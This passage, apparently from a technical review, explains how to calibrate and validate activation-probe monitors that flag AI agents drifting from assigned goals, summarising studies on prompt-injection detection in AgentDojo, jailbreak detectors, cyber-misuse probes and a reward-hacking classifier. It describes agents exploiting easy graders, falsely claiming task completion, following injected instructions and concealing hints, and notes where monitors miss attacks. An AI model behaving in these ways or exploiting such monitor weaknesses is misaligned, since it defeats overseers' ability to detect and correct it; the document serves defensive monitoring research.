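The simplest choice is r = 1, which puts the threshold at the highest score in any calibration run. To see how many runs this needs, let t be the score that exactly 5% of all safe runs would exceed. The threshold is too low only if it falls below t, which happens only if all m calibration runs stay below t. Each run does so with probability 0.95, so the probability that all of them do is 0.95ᵐ. Keeping this at or below 5% requires

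m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

A 5% budget at 95% confidence therefore needs at least 59 safe runs. The confidence level means that at least 95% of the calibration sets a builder might collect would give a threshold within the budget. At the same confidence, a 10% budget needs at least 29 runs, and a 1% budget needs at least 299.

Larger calibration sets allow a lower threshold. If scores have no ties, the true false-positive rate at the r-th highest score from m calibration runs follows a beta distribution with parameters r and m − r + 1. The builder takes the largest r for which the 95th percentile of this distribution is within the budget. For a 5% budget, the builder can use the second-highest score with 100 runs and the twelfth-highest with 372. The average false-positive rate is r/(m + 1), or 1.7% with 59 runs and 3.2% with 372. With a small calibration set, the builder therefore has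 to set a higher threshold than the budget requires, which will miss more drift.

A weaker guarantee needs only 19 safe runs. If the threshold is their highest score, a new safe run is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold and causing a false alarm. But this 5% is an average over all possible calibration sets. For any one set of 19, the true false-alarm rate is above 5% with probability 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%.

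*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) uses an average guarantee that also needs 19 trajectories at 5%, but it limits the share of time windows flagged, not the share of runs. Before an agent acts on a prediction of how long an industrial machine will last, the monitor compares it with earlier predictions that it accepted, so one wrong rejection can lead to more. With the threshold set to flag 5% of individual windows, the running monitor flagged 14.0% of clean ones. Calibrating on whole trajectories reduced this to 2.7%. A goal monitor that adds up evidence across steps also depends on its earlier steps, so its builder should calibrate it on whole runs too.

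### Separate thresholds for different depths

If the mean score rises over a run, a single threshold has to be above the late scores and may be too high for the early ones. Suppose safe runs peak at about 1 in their first tenth and 4 in their last. A threshold above 4 would miss an agent that drifts early and scores 3.

Ten separate thresholds, one for each tenth of the run, would catch that agent, but they need far more data. Every run passes through all ten parts and can raise a false alarm in each. To keep the total within 5%, the builder can give each part a budget of 0.5%. There are also ten chances to set a threshold too low, so the 5% error probability has to be split into ten parts of 0.5%. Each threshold then needs

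m ≥ ln 0.005 / ln 0.995 = 1,057.01

or about 1,060 safe runs, compared with 59 for the single threshold. The same runs can serve all ten thresholds, but only if they all reach the last part.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) splits the error probability in this way to decide when a model should decline to answer a question. It sets separate thresholds for groups of questions and leaves out any group with fewer than 30 calibration examples. A single threshold for all questions exceeded its error budget in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed. The mix of depths can change too, for example if an operator calibrates on runs of 20 to 60 steps and later gives the agent mostly 60-step tasks. In the two main comparisons, however, the share of questions that models answered was 22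 to 37 percentage points lower with separate thresholds than with a single one.

Builders can use fewer runs if they fix the pattern of thresholds on one set of runs and shift it by a single number chosen on another. They first estimate a typical peak score t_d for each depth d. For each fresh safe run, they then record the largest value of s − t_d at any step, where s is the score. They set one threshold from these values. Only this number depends on the fresh runs, so 59 of them are enough for the 5% limit on false alarms. Arunkumar and colleagues similarly multiply a fixed set of thresholds by a common factor. The guarantee applies to the run as a whole, so false alarms may still cluster at one depth.

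### Gao's tests with agents

Gao applied the whole-unit method to two agent benchmarks, fixing the procedure before the test. In AgentDojo, an agent works with simulated tools, and some tool results contain injected instructions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct attempted each case ten times. Probes read layer 14 at the first model call after the injected text, before the model responded, and predicted whether it would go on to carry out the injected task. Gao used 345 cases for fitting, 119 for calibration and 119 for testing, with different user tasks in each group.

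Each case was evaluated as a whole, across all ten of its attempts. A case counted as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts exceeded the threshold and as a detection if any of its unsafe attempts did. Of the 82 test cases that could be scored, 75 had at least one safe attempt and 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, so 31 had both and were used to measure both false alarms and detections. The calibration set had 100 cases with safe attempts, enough to set thresholds for both budgets.

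| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% budget | Caught, 5% budget | False alarms, 10% budget | Caught, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.786 | 2.7% | 2 of 38 | 20.0% | 22 of 38 |
| Last-token activation | 0.803 | 0% | 2 of 38 | 18.7% | 20 of 38 |
| Text and last-token activation | 0.799 | 0% | 1 of 38 | 20.0% | 22 of 38 |
| Mean activation | 0.922 | 0% | 0 of 38 | 0% | 4 of 38 |

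The mean-activation monitor had by far the highest AUROC, yet it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting. Its AUROC compares single attempts, while those of the other three monitors compare whole cases, so the AUROCs do not rank the monitors fairly. Catching none of 38 cases is also consistent with a true detection rate of up to about 9%.

At the 10% setting, the other three monitors had about twice as many false alarms as intended. The last-token monitor flagged 14 of 75 safe cases, but its threshold's position among the calibration scores implied about four. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more would have been 0.17%.

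The results also depend on how many attempts count as one unit. In a later analysis at the 5% setting, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases with one attempt per case, 6 of 31 with three, 3 of 33 with five, and 2 of 38 with ten. These numbers are small, but the decline makes sense. The maximum score grows with the number of attempts, as it does with the number of tokens, so the threshold has to rise. Longer runs should have the same effect.

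The second benchmark, ST-WebAgentBench, has agents work in a web application for managing customer records. The probe read the same model before each browser action and predicted whether the task would fail. It reached an AUROC of 0.874, and the test runs contained 2,237 scored actions. But runs built from the same task template are related, so the number of independent templates limits calibration, and only 23 in the calibration set had safe runs. A 10% false-alarm budget requires 29 and a 5% budget requires 59, so Gao set no threshold. Gao rightly does not count the resulting lack of false alarms as a success.

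### Three ways to fail

Gao separates three causes of failure, each with a different remedy. ST-WebAgentBench had too few calibration runs, so more independent tasks would have helped, but more scored steps from the same runs would not.

Poor separation in the tail is a different problem. The highest-scoring safe cases outscore many of the unsafe ones, so no strict threshold can catch most of the unsafe cases. Gao found milder forms of this problem in two data sets without agents, one of high-stakes inputs from McKenzie and colleagues and one that tests whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request. Monitors that combined text and activations had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 and kept within their false-alarm budgets, but at the 5% setting they caught 64.2% and 71.9% of positive cases, short of the 80% that Gao had required. Many operators might still want such an alarm. Adding activations to the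 text monitor raised detection at that setting by 26 and 11 percentage points.

Training a probe specifically for low false-positive rates might improve detection at those rates. When Gao did this for refusals, detection at the 10% setting rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms, even though AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. Selecting by AUROC would therefore have picked the worse probe for that setting. However, a version trained for the 5% setting detected only 57.4%, down from 71.9%.

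The excess false alarms in AgentDojo were probably due to the remaining cause, a difference between the calibration data and the data in use. More calibration cases of the same kind would only have set the wrong threshold more precisely. An overall rate can also hide large differences between kinds of task. At the 5% setting, all the detections came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace. The text monitor's two false alarms also came from those tasks, so its false-positive rate was 14.3% on them and 2.7% overall.

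Gao cautions that the two agent tests cannot establish that activation monitors fail in general. Both used one 7-billion-parameter model and one layer. The AgentDojo test covered a single type of attack and had 38 unsafe cases, below the planned minimum of 40. It also treated ten attempts as one unit, so its results do not describe an agent that runs once. Gao trained the probes on runs from the same benchmarks, so neither test measures transfer from short prompts. The results do make it less likely that training on agent runs will be enough to produce a reliable alarm.

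### An alarm that held on long sessions

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) had much more data and got much better results in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their probe reads the activations of Beam-501B-A23B, a large language model, at every token to detect harmful hacking requests or assistance. The probe is not linear, because it is a small recurrent network that carries information from one token to the next. They trained it on about a million labelled segments of agent conversations.

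The researchers chose separate alarm thresholds for users' requests and the model's assistance, then shifted both by the same amount until at most 5% of 3,846 harmless validation conversations raised any alarm. On new conversations, the false-alarm rate was 5.44%, a difference that chance could explain. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful segments.

The thresholds also held on 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, the longest of which had 1.02 million tokens. The probe flagged 0.56% of them, even though no calibration conversation was longer than about 221,000 tokens. A probe that scored each token separately flagged 0.65%, and one that used attention pooling flagged 1.62%. A threshold set on shorter conversations can therefore still hold on much longer ones.

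The new rate was still nine times lower than intended, probably because the calibration conversations included security work, which looks more like an attack than ordinary coding. An alarm with too high a threshold for its setting may miss more attacks, but these sessions contained none, so the miss rate could not be measured. In a separate test on synthetic conversations, Alfano and colleagues found that the probe separated harmful from harmless segments less well when more text preceded them. Hacking is also easier to recognise from the text than a change of objective, so a goal probe might need even more data to do as well.

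### Thresholds carried over to new text

Someone who builds a probe on short prompts would like to reuse both its direction and its alarm threshold on long runs. In the Gemini study described earlier, thresholds set on short inputs kept false alarms low on long inputs with some pooling rules but not others.

The kind of text can change the alarm rate even when length changes little. Zhang, Shang and Li set a threshold that 10% of tokens exceeded in a general text collection. On new text from the same collection, 10.1% of tokens exceeded it. The rate was 12.7% for chat instructions, 11.3% for 600-token contexts, 5.7% for school mathematics problems and 3.8% for answers full of numbers. These are not measured false-positive rates, because nobody had labelled which tokens the model was really reciting. But the differences grow with repeated checks, since the chance of at least one alarm in ten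 independent checks is 32% at a rate of 3.8% and 74% at a rate of 12.7%. A trading agent reads both price tables and emails, so its alarm rate could change from step to step because of the text alone.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how well a threshold set on curated prompts holds up on prompts from real users. They tested jailbreak detectors on four chat models. One detector was a logistic regression on activations, trained on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. They set its threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations. The table also shows the results after they reset the threshold on other ToxicChat prompts. The detection figures are averages over twelve families of attack.

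| Model | AUROC | False alarms, old threshold | Attacks caught, old threshold | Attacks caught, reset to 5% | Attacks caught, reset to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.950 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.938 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.881 | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.889 | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

Resetting the threshold brought false alarms back to roughly 5% or below, but the high detection rates had depended on the excess false alarms. One likely reason the initial threshold was too low is that the probe's training set also contained Dolly prompts, which received unusually low scores. Someone who trains a goal probe on short prompts and sets its threshold on more prompts of the same kind would repeat this mistake.

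Some attacks also escape detection almost entirely, which the averages obscure. One family of attacks adds a specially chosen string to the end of a request. On Llama-2, the linear probe ranked these attacks above harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.882 but caught only 0.2% of them at the 5% setting. Another detector, which compares a prompt's activations with stored examples, caught 11.4% of them at a measured false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Most of the scores it gave the attacks must have fallen in a narrow range just below the first threshold. Scores for runs that drift for the same reason could cluster in the same way, and a small error in the threshold would then be enough to make an alarm catch almost none of those runs instead of nearly all of them.

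A threshold that raises no false alarms in calibration can still raise many after a change of this kind. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail that compares texts for similarity and does not use activations. At the chosen threshold, it flagged none of the 192 calibration replies from either of two models. If the replies had been independent, this would have put the false-positive rate on similar data below about 1.6% with 95% confidence. On new request templates and source formats, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of harmless replies from one model and 35.9% from the other.

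### What recalibration needs and when it fails

A builder who only wants to limit false alarms needs safe runs but no examples of drift, though someone still has to check that the runs are safe. If one of 60 calibration runs contains unnoticed drift and has the highest score, its score will be the threshold at r = 1, and the alarm will miss every drifting run that scores lower. Reading the few highest-scoring runs by hand takes little effort and guards against this.

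Estimating the miss rate requires runs with known drift. The formula for safe runs applies here too. If an alarm catches all of 14 independent drifting runs, the miss rate is below 20% with 95% confidence, because 0.8¹⁴ is 4.4%. A single miss means more runs are needed. Drift is now rare in strong models, so even 14 natural examples may be hard to find.

Choosing the threshold that makes the fewest errors overall requires labeled examples of both classes, in the proportions the monitor will encounter. *Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) shows how poorly a threshold can perform on new data without them. Its linear probe was trained on one collection of videos to predict whether a video-language model had seen enough of a video to answer a question. On a different collection, the unchanged probe had an AUROC of 0.748. Only 13% of the new video windows contained enough evidence,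 but at the old threshold the probe classified 99.3% of all the new windows as ready, so its accuracy was 0.138. Choosing a threshold on the new data raised accuracy to 0.868.

Resetting the threshold with labels from just eight of the new videos gave an accuracy of 0.865, but always answering "not ready" would have scored 0.869. By this measure, the repaired threshold was no better than ignoring the probe. Goal drift is probably rarer than the "ready" cases here, which made up about 13% of the total, and that would make accuracy an even worse guide. The result also depended on how the threshold was chosen. With the same eight videos, a rule that weighted the error rates of the two classes equally reached an accuracy of only 0.696.

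Changing the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores, so recalibration cannot help when safe runs outscore drifting ones in the tail or when the probe direction's sign has reversed. It also helps less when the shift in scores varies between runs. Suppose a context full of financial news adds 3 to every score, drift adds 2, and safe runs otherwise score 0. A threshold high enough to avoid false alarms on safe runs with financial news will miss drift in runs without it. Separate thresholds would help only if the monitor could distinguish the two kinds of run.

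A probe with no acceptable threshold may still help people decide which runs to examine first. On one of their other video collections, Ben-Ami and colleagues used a probe to pick the best moment to answer and got 67.6% of questions right, compared with 60.6% when they used the model's own confidence. Reviewers with time for 20 runs out of 1,000 could similarly read the 20 with the highest scores. More false positives are also acceptable when an alarm only sends a run to a slower, more accurate monitor than when it stops the agent. Both uses still require drift to appear among the highest scores, so builders should measure how much of it the probe catches in the number of runs they have time to review.

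## Whether a late probe score shows the agent's objective

A goal probe can have well-scaled activations, a suitable pooling rule and a reliable threshold, and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose it gives a high score for profit at step 50 of a trading run, and the agent has in fact been buying oil stocks. The score looks correct, but it has at least four possible sources:

- the agent's objective, as it guides the next trade
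- text about profit in the context, such as the system prompt or an angry email
- the kind of task, if most portfolio tasks in the training data had profit as the goal
- the agent's situation, such as being about to place an order

In ordinary runs, an agent's trades serve the objective named in its instructions, so a probe could learn to detect either the instructed objective or the one the trades serve and do equally well. Once the agent drifts, its trades serve a different objective from the one in its instructions.

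### A reward-hacking score inside an agent

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure of success without doing the intended task. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) applied a reward-hacking classifier from ordinary text generation to agents. They had fine-tuned models on harmless data, examples of reward hacking, or mixtures of the two. They used a sparse autoencoder to turn the activations into features, then trained a linear classifier on those features to distinguish the version trained only on hacking from the version trained only on harmless data.

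The agents then worked in a version of ALFWorld, the household simulation, with added actions that earn undeserved reward, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that the task is complete. At each step, Wilhelm and Kao tried to predict whether the next action would be bad in a broad sense (for example, invalid or counterproductive) or an explicit exploit. They used the classifier's scores over the agent's reasoning, the model's uncertainty about its next token (entropy), and facts about the context such as the step number and the previous action.

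The main measure of success was AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are true cases, recall is the share of true cases that the monitor flags, and AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. If ten steps include two exploits, and the monitor ranks them first and fourth, precision is 1/1 at the first exploit and 2/4 at the second, so AUPRC is 0.75. A random ranking would score about the base rate on average, here 0.2, so the gain over random ranking is 0.55.

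When true cases are rare, high-ranking false alarms lower AUPRC more than AUROC. Suppose 1,000 steps include two exploits, and the probe ranks them 11th and 12th. AUROC is 0.99 because each exploit ranks above 988 of the 998 harmless steps, but AUPRC is only 0.13 because ten harmless steps rank above both exploits. The table gives the results for Qwen, the model with the most complete data.

| Next action | Information used | AUROC | AUPRC | Gain over base rate |
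|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (53% of steps) | Activation score | 0.565 | 0.549 | 0.020 |
| Bad | Entropy | 0.601 | 0.632 | 0.102 |
| Bad | Activation, entropy and context | 0.667 | 0.693 | 0.164 |
| Exploit (2.5% of steps) | Activation score | 0.769 | 0.134 | 0.109 |
| Exploit | Activation and entropy | 0.744 | 0.156 | 0.131 |
| Exploit | Activation, entropy and context | 0.756 | 0.137 | 0.111 |

The activation score hardly predicts bad actions, which is unsurprising because many of them are probably clumsy rather than dishonest. It predicts exploits much better. Adding entropy raises AUPRC for exploits by 0.022 but lowers AUROC, so the case for combining the signals is weaker here than for bad actions. An alarm based on the activation score would still be hard to use. Flagging the top 20% of steps catches 68% of the exploits, but only about one in twelve flagged steps is an exploit.

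The averages for each Qwen version are harder to reconcile with the idea that the score shows what the agent is about to do.

| Training data | Steps | Mean activation score | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | 2,786 | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| 5% hacking | 609 | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| 10% hacking | 609 | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| 50% hacking | 609 | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| Hacking only | 2,709 | 0.966 | 1.9% |

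The version with the highest mean score exploited far less than the half-and-half version, and the 10% version scored lower than the harmless one but exploited more. (The exploit rates seem to count each exploit twice, since they imply about 368 exploits and the prediction data contain 184. Halving the rates doesn't change the order.) The same mismatch appears in Falcon, another of the models, whose hacking-only version had a mean score of 0.999 and never exploited, while its harmless version averaged 0.075 and exploited in 4.3% of steps.

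Wilhelm and Kao explain this by treating the score as a sign of a latent state that may have no effect on behaviour when the environment offers nothing to exploit. In symbols,

P(exploit) = P(opportunity) × P(exploit | opportunity)

An agent that has an opportunity to exploit in 5% of steps and takes 60% of those opportunities exploits in 3% of steps. If a probe detected this disposition perfectly at every step, it would look wrong 97% of the time when compared with the agent's actions. A trading agent that has adopted profit as its goal is just as hard to catch from its trades in a quarter when the fastest-growing companies are also the cleanest, because seeking profit and favoring clean companies lead to the same trades.

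Opportunity complicates the interpretation of scores, but it probably doesn't explain this table, since all the versions acted in the same environment with the same easy grader. A simpler explanation for the hacking-only version's top score is that the classifier was trained to distinguish that version from the harmless one. A high score may therefore reflect resemblance to the hacking-only version more than intent to exploit.

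A predictor could also score well on the pooled results just by identifying which version was running. The half-and-half version accounts for only 8% of the steps but about 137 of the 184 exploits, so a predictor based only on the version would have an AUPRC of about 0.18 and an AUROC of about 0.9, better than anything in the first table. Within the half-and-half version, the activation score alone reached an AUROC of 0.834, so it contained some information about individual steps. But that figure is the best of several settings and is based on only 39 exploits.

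In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the same kind of monitor predicted whether Qwen would buy something at the next step with an AUROC of 0.648, and whether it would make a bad purchase with an AUROC of 0.596. For Llama, the figures were 0.790 and 0.649. The monitor was better at predicting purchases in general than bad ones, which would be expected if it partly tracked the agent's situation. However, Qwen made only 30 bad purchases and Llama only 12, and Wilhelm and Kao did not separate the contributions of activation and entropy in WebShop.

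These results suggest testing a goal probe only on steps where the two objectives would lead to different actions and the agent can take either one. A high score at any other step counts as neither a hit nor a false alarm.

### Where in a step to read, and whether a linear probe is enough

In their maze study, Arghal and colleagues tried to reconstruct the whole maze from GPT-OSS-20B's activations. Their probes took the activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether the square held a wall, open space, the agent or the goal. A two-layer network was right about 70% of the time, compared with 39% for a linear probe.

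This gap is their evidence that the model encodes the map non-linearly, but the design put the linear probe at a disadvantage. For the square in column i and row j, its score for "goal" is

s = w·x + p·i + q·j + b

The activation x adds the same amount to every square's score, and the slopes p and q are the same in every maze. The score therefore rises towards the same edge or corner wherever the goal is. This would be true even if two entries of x listed the goal's column and row. A fairer test would train a linear probe to predict the column and row from x alone.

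Their results were more encouraging for linear probes when the target was the number of moves left to the goal, which requires no coordinates. Before the model reasoned, a linear probe explained 42% of the variance in this distance and the network explained 40%. After reasoning, they explained 47% and 36%, although the network's average error was slightly smaller both times. So a linear probe read at least one goal-dependent quantity about as well as the network did. A builder should train a small nonlinear probe alongside the linear one, and check that both could represent the answer before drawing conclusions about the model.

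During reasoning, the information that could be decoded shifted from broad cues to the next move. The accuracy of the reconstructed map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it, and the probe located the goal less accurately. Accuracy on the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Even before reasoning, when longer plans were easier to decode, the probe got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time.

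A probe for the goal's location would therefore give a weaker reading just before each move, even though the agent was still heading for the goal. A builder who trains the probe on the last token of short prompts, before any reasoning, and then applies it just before the agent acts could mistake every step for partial drift. The training and test activations should come from the same point in the step. Reading both before the reasoning and just before the action would be better still, since the earlier activations seem to reflect more of the broader plan and the later ones more of the action. The experiment cannot show whether this pattern holds deep into a run, because the prompt displayed the whole current maze at every move and the agent had little to remember.

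The reconstructed maps also help to distinguish mistaken beliefs from changed goals. Of the moves that were wrong in the true maze, 58% on average were right in the maze the probe reconstructed, so an agent that walks away from the goal may be mistaken about where it is. The reconstruction only roughly reflects the agent's beliefs, though, because the best route through the true maze matched the agent's moves more often (87%) than the best route through the reconstructed one (82.5%).

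### What activations can add to the text

There is a general argument that a probe cannot reveal anything the transcript lacks. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states, a model's hidden state at one position depends only on the tokens up to that position. With the weights fixed, the activations A at step 50 are therefore a function of the context C. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, then gives

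I(Y; A) ≤ I(Y; C)

where Y is whatever the probe predicts, here the agent's objective. I is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from knowing the other. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this to probes for grammar and concluded that a model's representations contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does.

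The two sides are equal if different contexts always produce different activations, because an unlimited reader could then recover the text from the activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that language models have this property. An unlimited reader who already had the transcript and the model's weights would learn nothing from a probe.

The inequality applies within one fixed model, so it doesn't rule out learning something about the weights from the activations. Suppose two models have produced the same transcript so far, but fine-tuning has given one of them a hidden preference for profit. Their activations can differ, while someone who has only the text cannot tell the models apart. When drift arises from the context, as in the trading simulation, the same weights produce both the faithful and the drifting runs, so the argument applies in full.

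Real readers are limited, however. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted message in code. It contains the enemy's plans, but they are of no use to someone who cannot decrypt it. Xu and colleagues define the information that a reader can use as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here V is the set of prediction rules available to the reader. Each H_V is the lowest average prediction loss that any rule in V can achieve, without X in the first term and with X in the second. Computation can increase this quantity. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the inequality because a feature creates no information and only makes existing information easier to use.

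Drift from an assigned goal illustrates the difference between the information available and what a linear probe can read, because detecting drift requires a comparison. Suppose one number is 1 if the operator assigned profit and 0 if the operator assigned low emissions, and a second number represents the goal the agent pursues in the same way. The agent has drifted when the two numbers differ. If all four combinations are equally common, a reader with no computational limits gets one full bit about drift from the two numbers. A linear probe gets nothing, because no weighted sum of the two does better than predicting a 50% chance of drift every time. But if an earlier layer of the model has computed a third number that is 1 when the first two differ and 0 otherwise, a linear probe can read the whole bit.

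A probe can therefore be useful even though the transcript contains everything it detects. The model has already processed a hundred thousand tokens, and a single dot product may recover a comparison that would take a person hours. Whether the model has computed that comparison is an empirical question. If a linear probe fails to detect drift, the only reason may be that the model never computed it.

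### How much the original computation helps

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse a monitor performs when it reads a reconstruction of the run. They showed four models anecdotes from an online forum, asked whether the writer was in the wrong, and added a hint about the user's opinion. The monitor had to detect whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. This is closer to detecting an objective than a topic, because the label concerns why the model gave its answer.

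The monitor was a small trained add-on that reads the model's stored computation for the whole exchange, so it was more powerful than a linear probe. Oldfield and colleagues trained one version on the original exchanges and others on altered copies: a replay with an added system prompt, the same text packed into a single message, and a paraphrase. All versions used the labels from the original run. Their simple baseline was the margin by which the model had preferred its answer to the alternative. The table gives the AUROC.

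| Model | Original | Added system prompt | Single message | Paraphrase | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The original computation beat the best altered copy by at most 0.014. In a second task, where an agent reviewed code changes that came with an injected instruction to accept them, the advantage was again about 0.01 for both models tested. The monitors could read information that exists only in activations. When Oldfield and colleagues added a random vector to the residual stream, monitors learned to identify its sign, which could not be inferred from the text. The small advantage in the main test therefore suggests that the original activations contained little information beyond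 what a fresh reading of the same text would supply.

The advantage was often larger when paraphrasing the anecdote changed whether the hint had made a difference, as it did in about 17% of test cases for Qwen3-14B. The answer margin did much worse on these cases, by as much as 0.275 in AUROC. Original activations may therefore be most useful where behaviour depends on small details of wording, and an average over all cases can hide this.

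This result means that an operator could store the transcripts and compute activations later with little loss of accuracy, at least for exchanges like these, which were at most a few thousand tokens long and ended in a one-token answer with no reasoning. It is not a comparison with a text-only reader, because the altered copies still ran through the same model.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, did make the comparison with text alone. They collected odd behaviours from ordinary prompts and found prompt edits that removed them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked another language model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of three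 tools that describe activations than with the transcript alone.

The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where the target model had been fine-tuned to hide something. This fits the argument about weights, since an objective planted by fine-tuning may leave no trace in the text, but Karvonen and colleagues do not establish that this is why the tools helped. Their tools also produce verbal descriptions, which almost never stated that one thing caused another. A probe trained directly on the outcome might do better.

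### The text-only control

A late probe score needs to be compared with the score of a text classifier trained on the same runs and labels and given all the text up to the token the probe reads. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that it has found anything beyond the visible text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found such a match for a method that trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. On questions such as what a country's currency is, the method was right 64% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, and so was the unmodified model given only the text.

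*Telling FIBS* (2026) shows how easily text in the context can reveal what a probe is meant to detect. It tests probes on cases where a model follows a hint and then conceals it. When the model's earlier reasoning stayed in the context, it mentioned the hint in 98–100% of deceptive cases but 60–74% of honest ones. The probes improved when this reasoning was included, and the paper acknowledges that part of the improvement may come from reading the hint there. A trading agent's reasoning could reveal its objective in the same way, through a remark such as "maximise returns this quarter".

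If the probe beats the text classifier, that rules out only the clues the classifier could use. The monitored model may just be better at extracting clues from the text. A probe on a different model of similar ability, reading the same transcript, would test this. If both probes do equally well, the signal is in the text and any capable model can extract it. The AgentDecept monitor must have relied on such a signal, because it detected false reports by Gemini models from the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash.

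*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) shows that this comparison needs care. It used probes to predict, from a question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. Probes on the model's own activations were mostly no better than probes on another model's. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 75–80% of the questions, so one model's success was a good predictor of the other's. On the questions where they differed, probes on the model's own activations did about 5% better for factual questions and no better for mathematics. The equivalent test for goals would give two models the same drifting context and evaluate the probes on cases where one model continues the drift and the other returns to the assigned goal.

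### Removing or swapping the goal text

A builder can test whether a score simply follows the stated goal by changing only that statement in the context. At step 50, the builder changes the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions, runs the model on the edited context, and scores the result with the probe. The agent then chooses its next trade. Some agents will follow the new instructions and others will carry on as before, as Qwen3-235B did when Menon and colleagues rewrote its instructions. The table shows invented average scores for such a test.

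| Stated goal | Next trades serve profit | Next trades serve low emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Low emissions | −2.0 | −3.0 |

Changing the text moves the score by 5.0 in either column, while a difference in behaviour moves it by only 1.0 in either row. The score therefore mostly reflects the instructions. The probe would appear very accurate on faithful runs, which fall in the top left and bottom right cells, but it would miss most drift from low emissions to profit, since those cases average −2.0. A probe that tracked the operative objective would show a large difference between columns and a small one between rows.

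Removing the goal text tests whether the score depends on an explicit statement of the goal. The builder also has to remove the places where the agent restates it. Even then, fifty steps of buying solar companies reveal the objective to an attentive reader, so a score that survives may come from the agent's past actions and not from its current intentions. If the score disappears, the probe may still be good, because the agent may have lost its goal along with the text. The builder therefore has to check whether the next action changed too. Wang, Luo and colleagues used a related safeguard when they deleted agents' reasoning, measuring recovery only where the deletion had changed the model's prediction of the next token.

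Any edit also makes the context slightly odd, and swapping the goal makes the agent appear to have disobeyed the new goal in its earlier actions. A second edit of the same length that rewords the goal without changing its meaning shows how much of the score shift comes from editing alone.

After either edit, the score could still come from the kind of task or the agent's situation. To rule these out, the builder needs to compare repeated runs of one task at the same step, with the same actions available in each, as described earlier; step-index residualization cannot replace this comparison.

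### Shuffled labels

A linear probe on activations with 4,096 entries can usually fit any labels on up to 4,097 training examples, so high training accuracy is uninformative. Retraining the probe on randomly shuffled labels shows how much of its test accuracy comes from flaws in the procedure. If the test data are sound, the retrained probes should have an average AUROC of about 0.5. If the real labels were unrelated to the activations, they would have a 1 in 200 chance of scoring higher than all of 199 shuffles.

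In agent data, labels should be shuffled between whole runs, so that all steps in a run keep the same label. If steps from one run appear in both the training and test sets, a probe can identify the run by the companies in its portfolio and predict the label it learned for that run. This still works when labels are shuffled by run, so the AUROC stays well above 0.5 and reveals the leak. Shuffling by step hides the leak because steps from the same run no longer share a label.

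Hewitt and Liang use a stricter version of label shuffling for grammar probes. They give every word type a random label and prefer probes that predict these labels badly. Pimentel and colleagues object that this penalizes memorization, which is part of knowing a language. This objection is weaker for a goal monitor, because memorizing past runs doesn't help it judge new ones. But shuffling can't show whether a probe detects an objective or just a topic, because it breaks the link between the labels and everything in the context. A probe that only detects the word "profit" will therefore pass.

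### Steering along the direction

It is still unclear whether the model uses the direction at all, but steering can test this. If steering along w towards profit makes the agent buy more oil stocks, and steering along random vectors of the same length does not, then the direction has a causal effect on the agent's behaviour.

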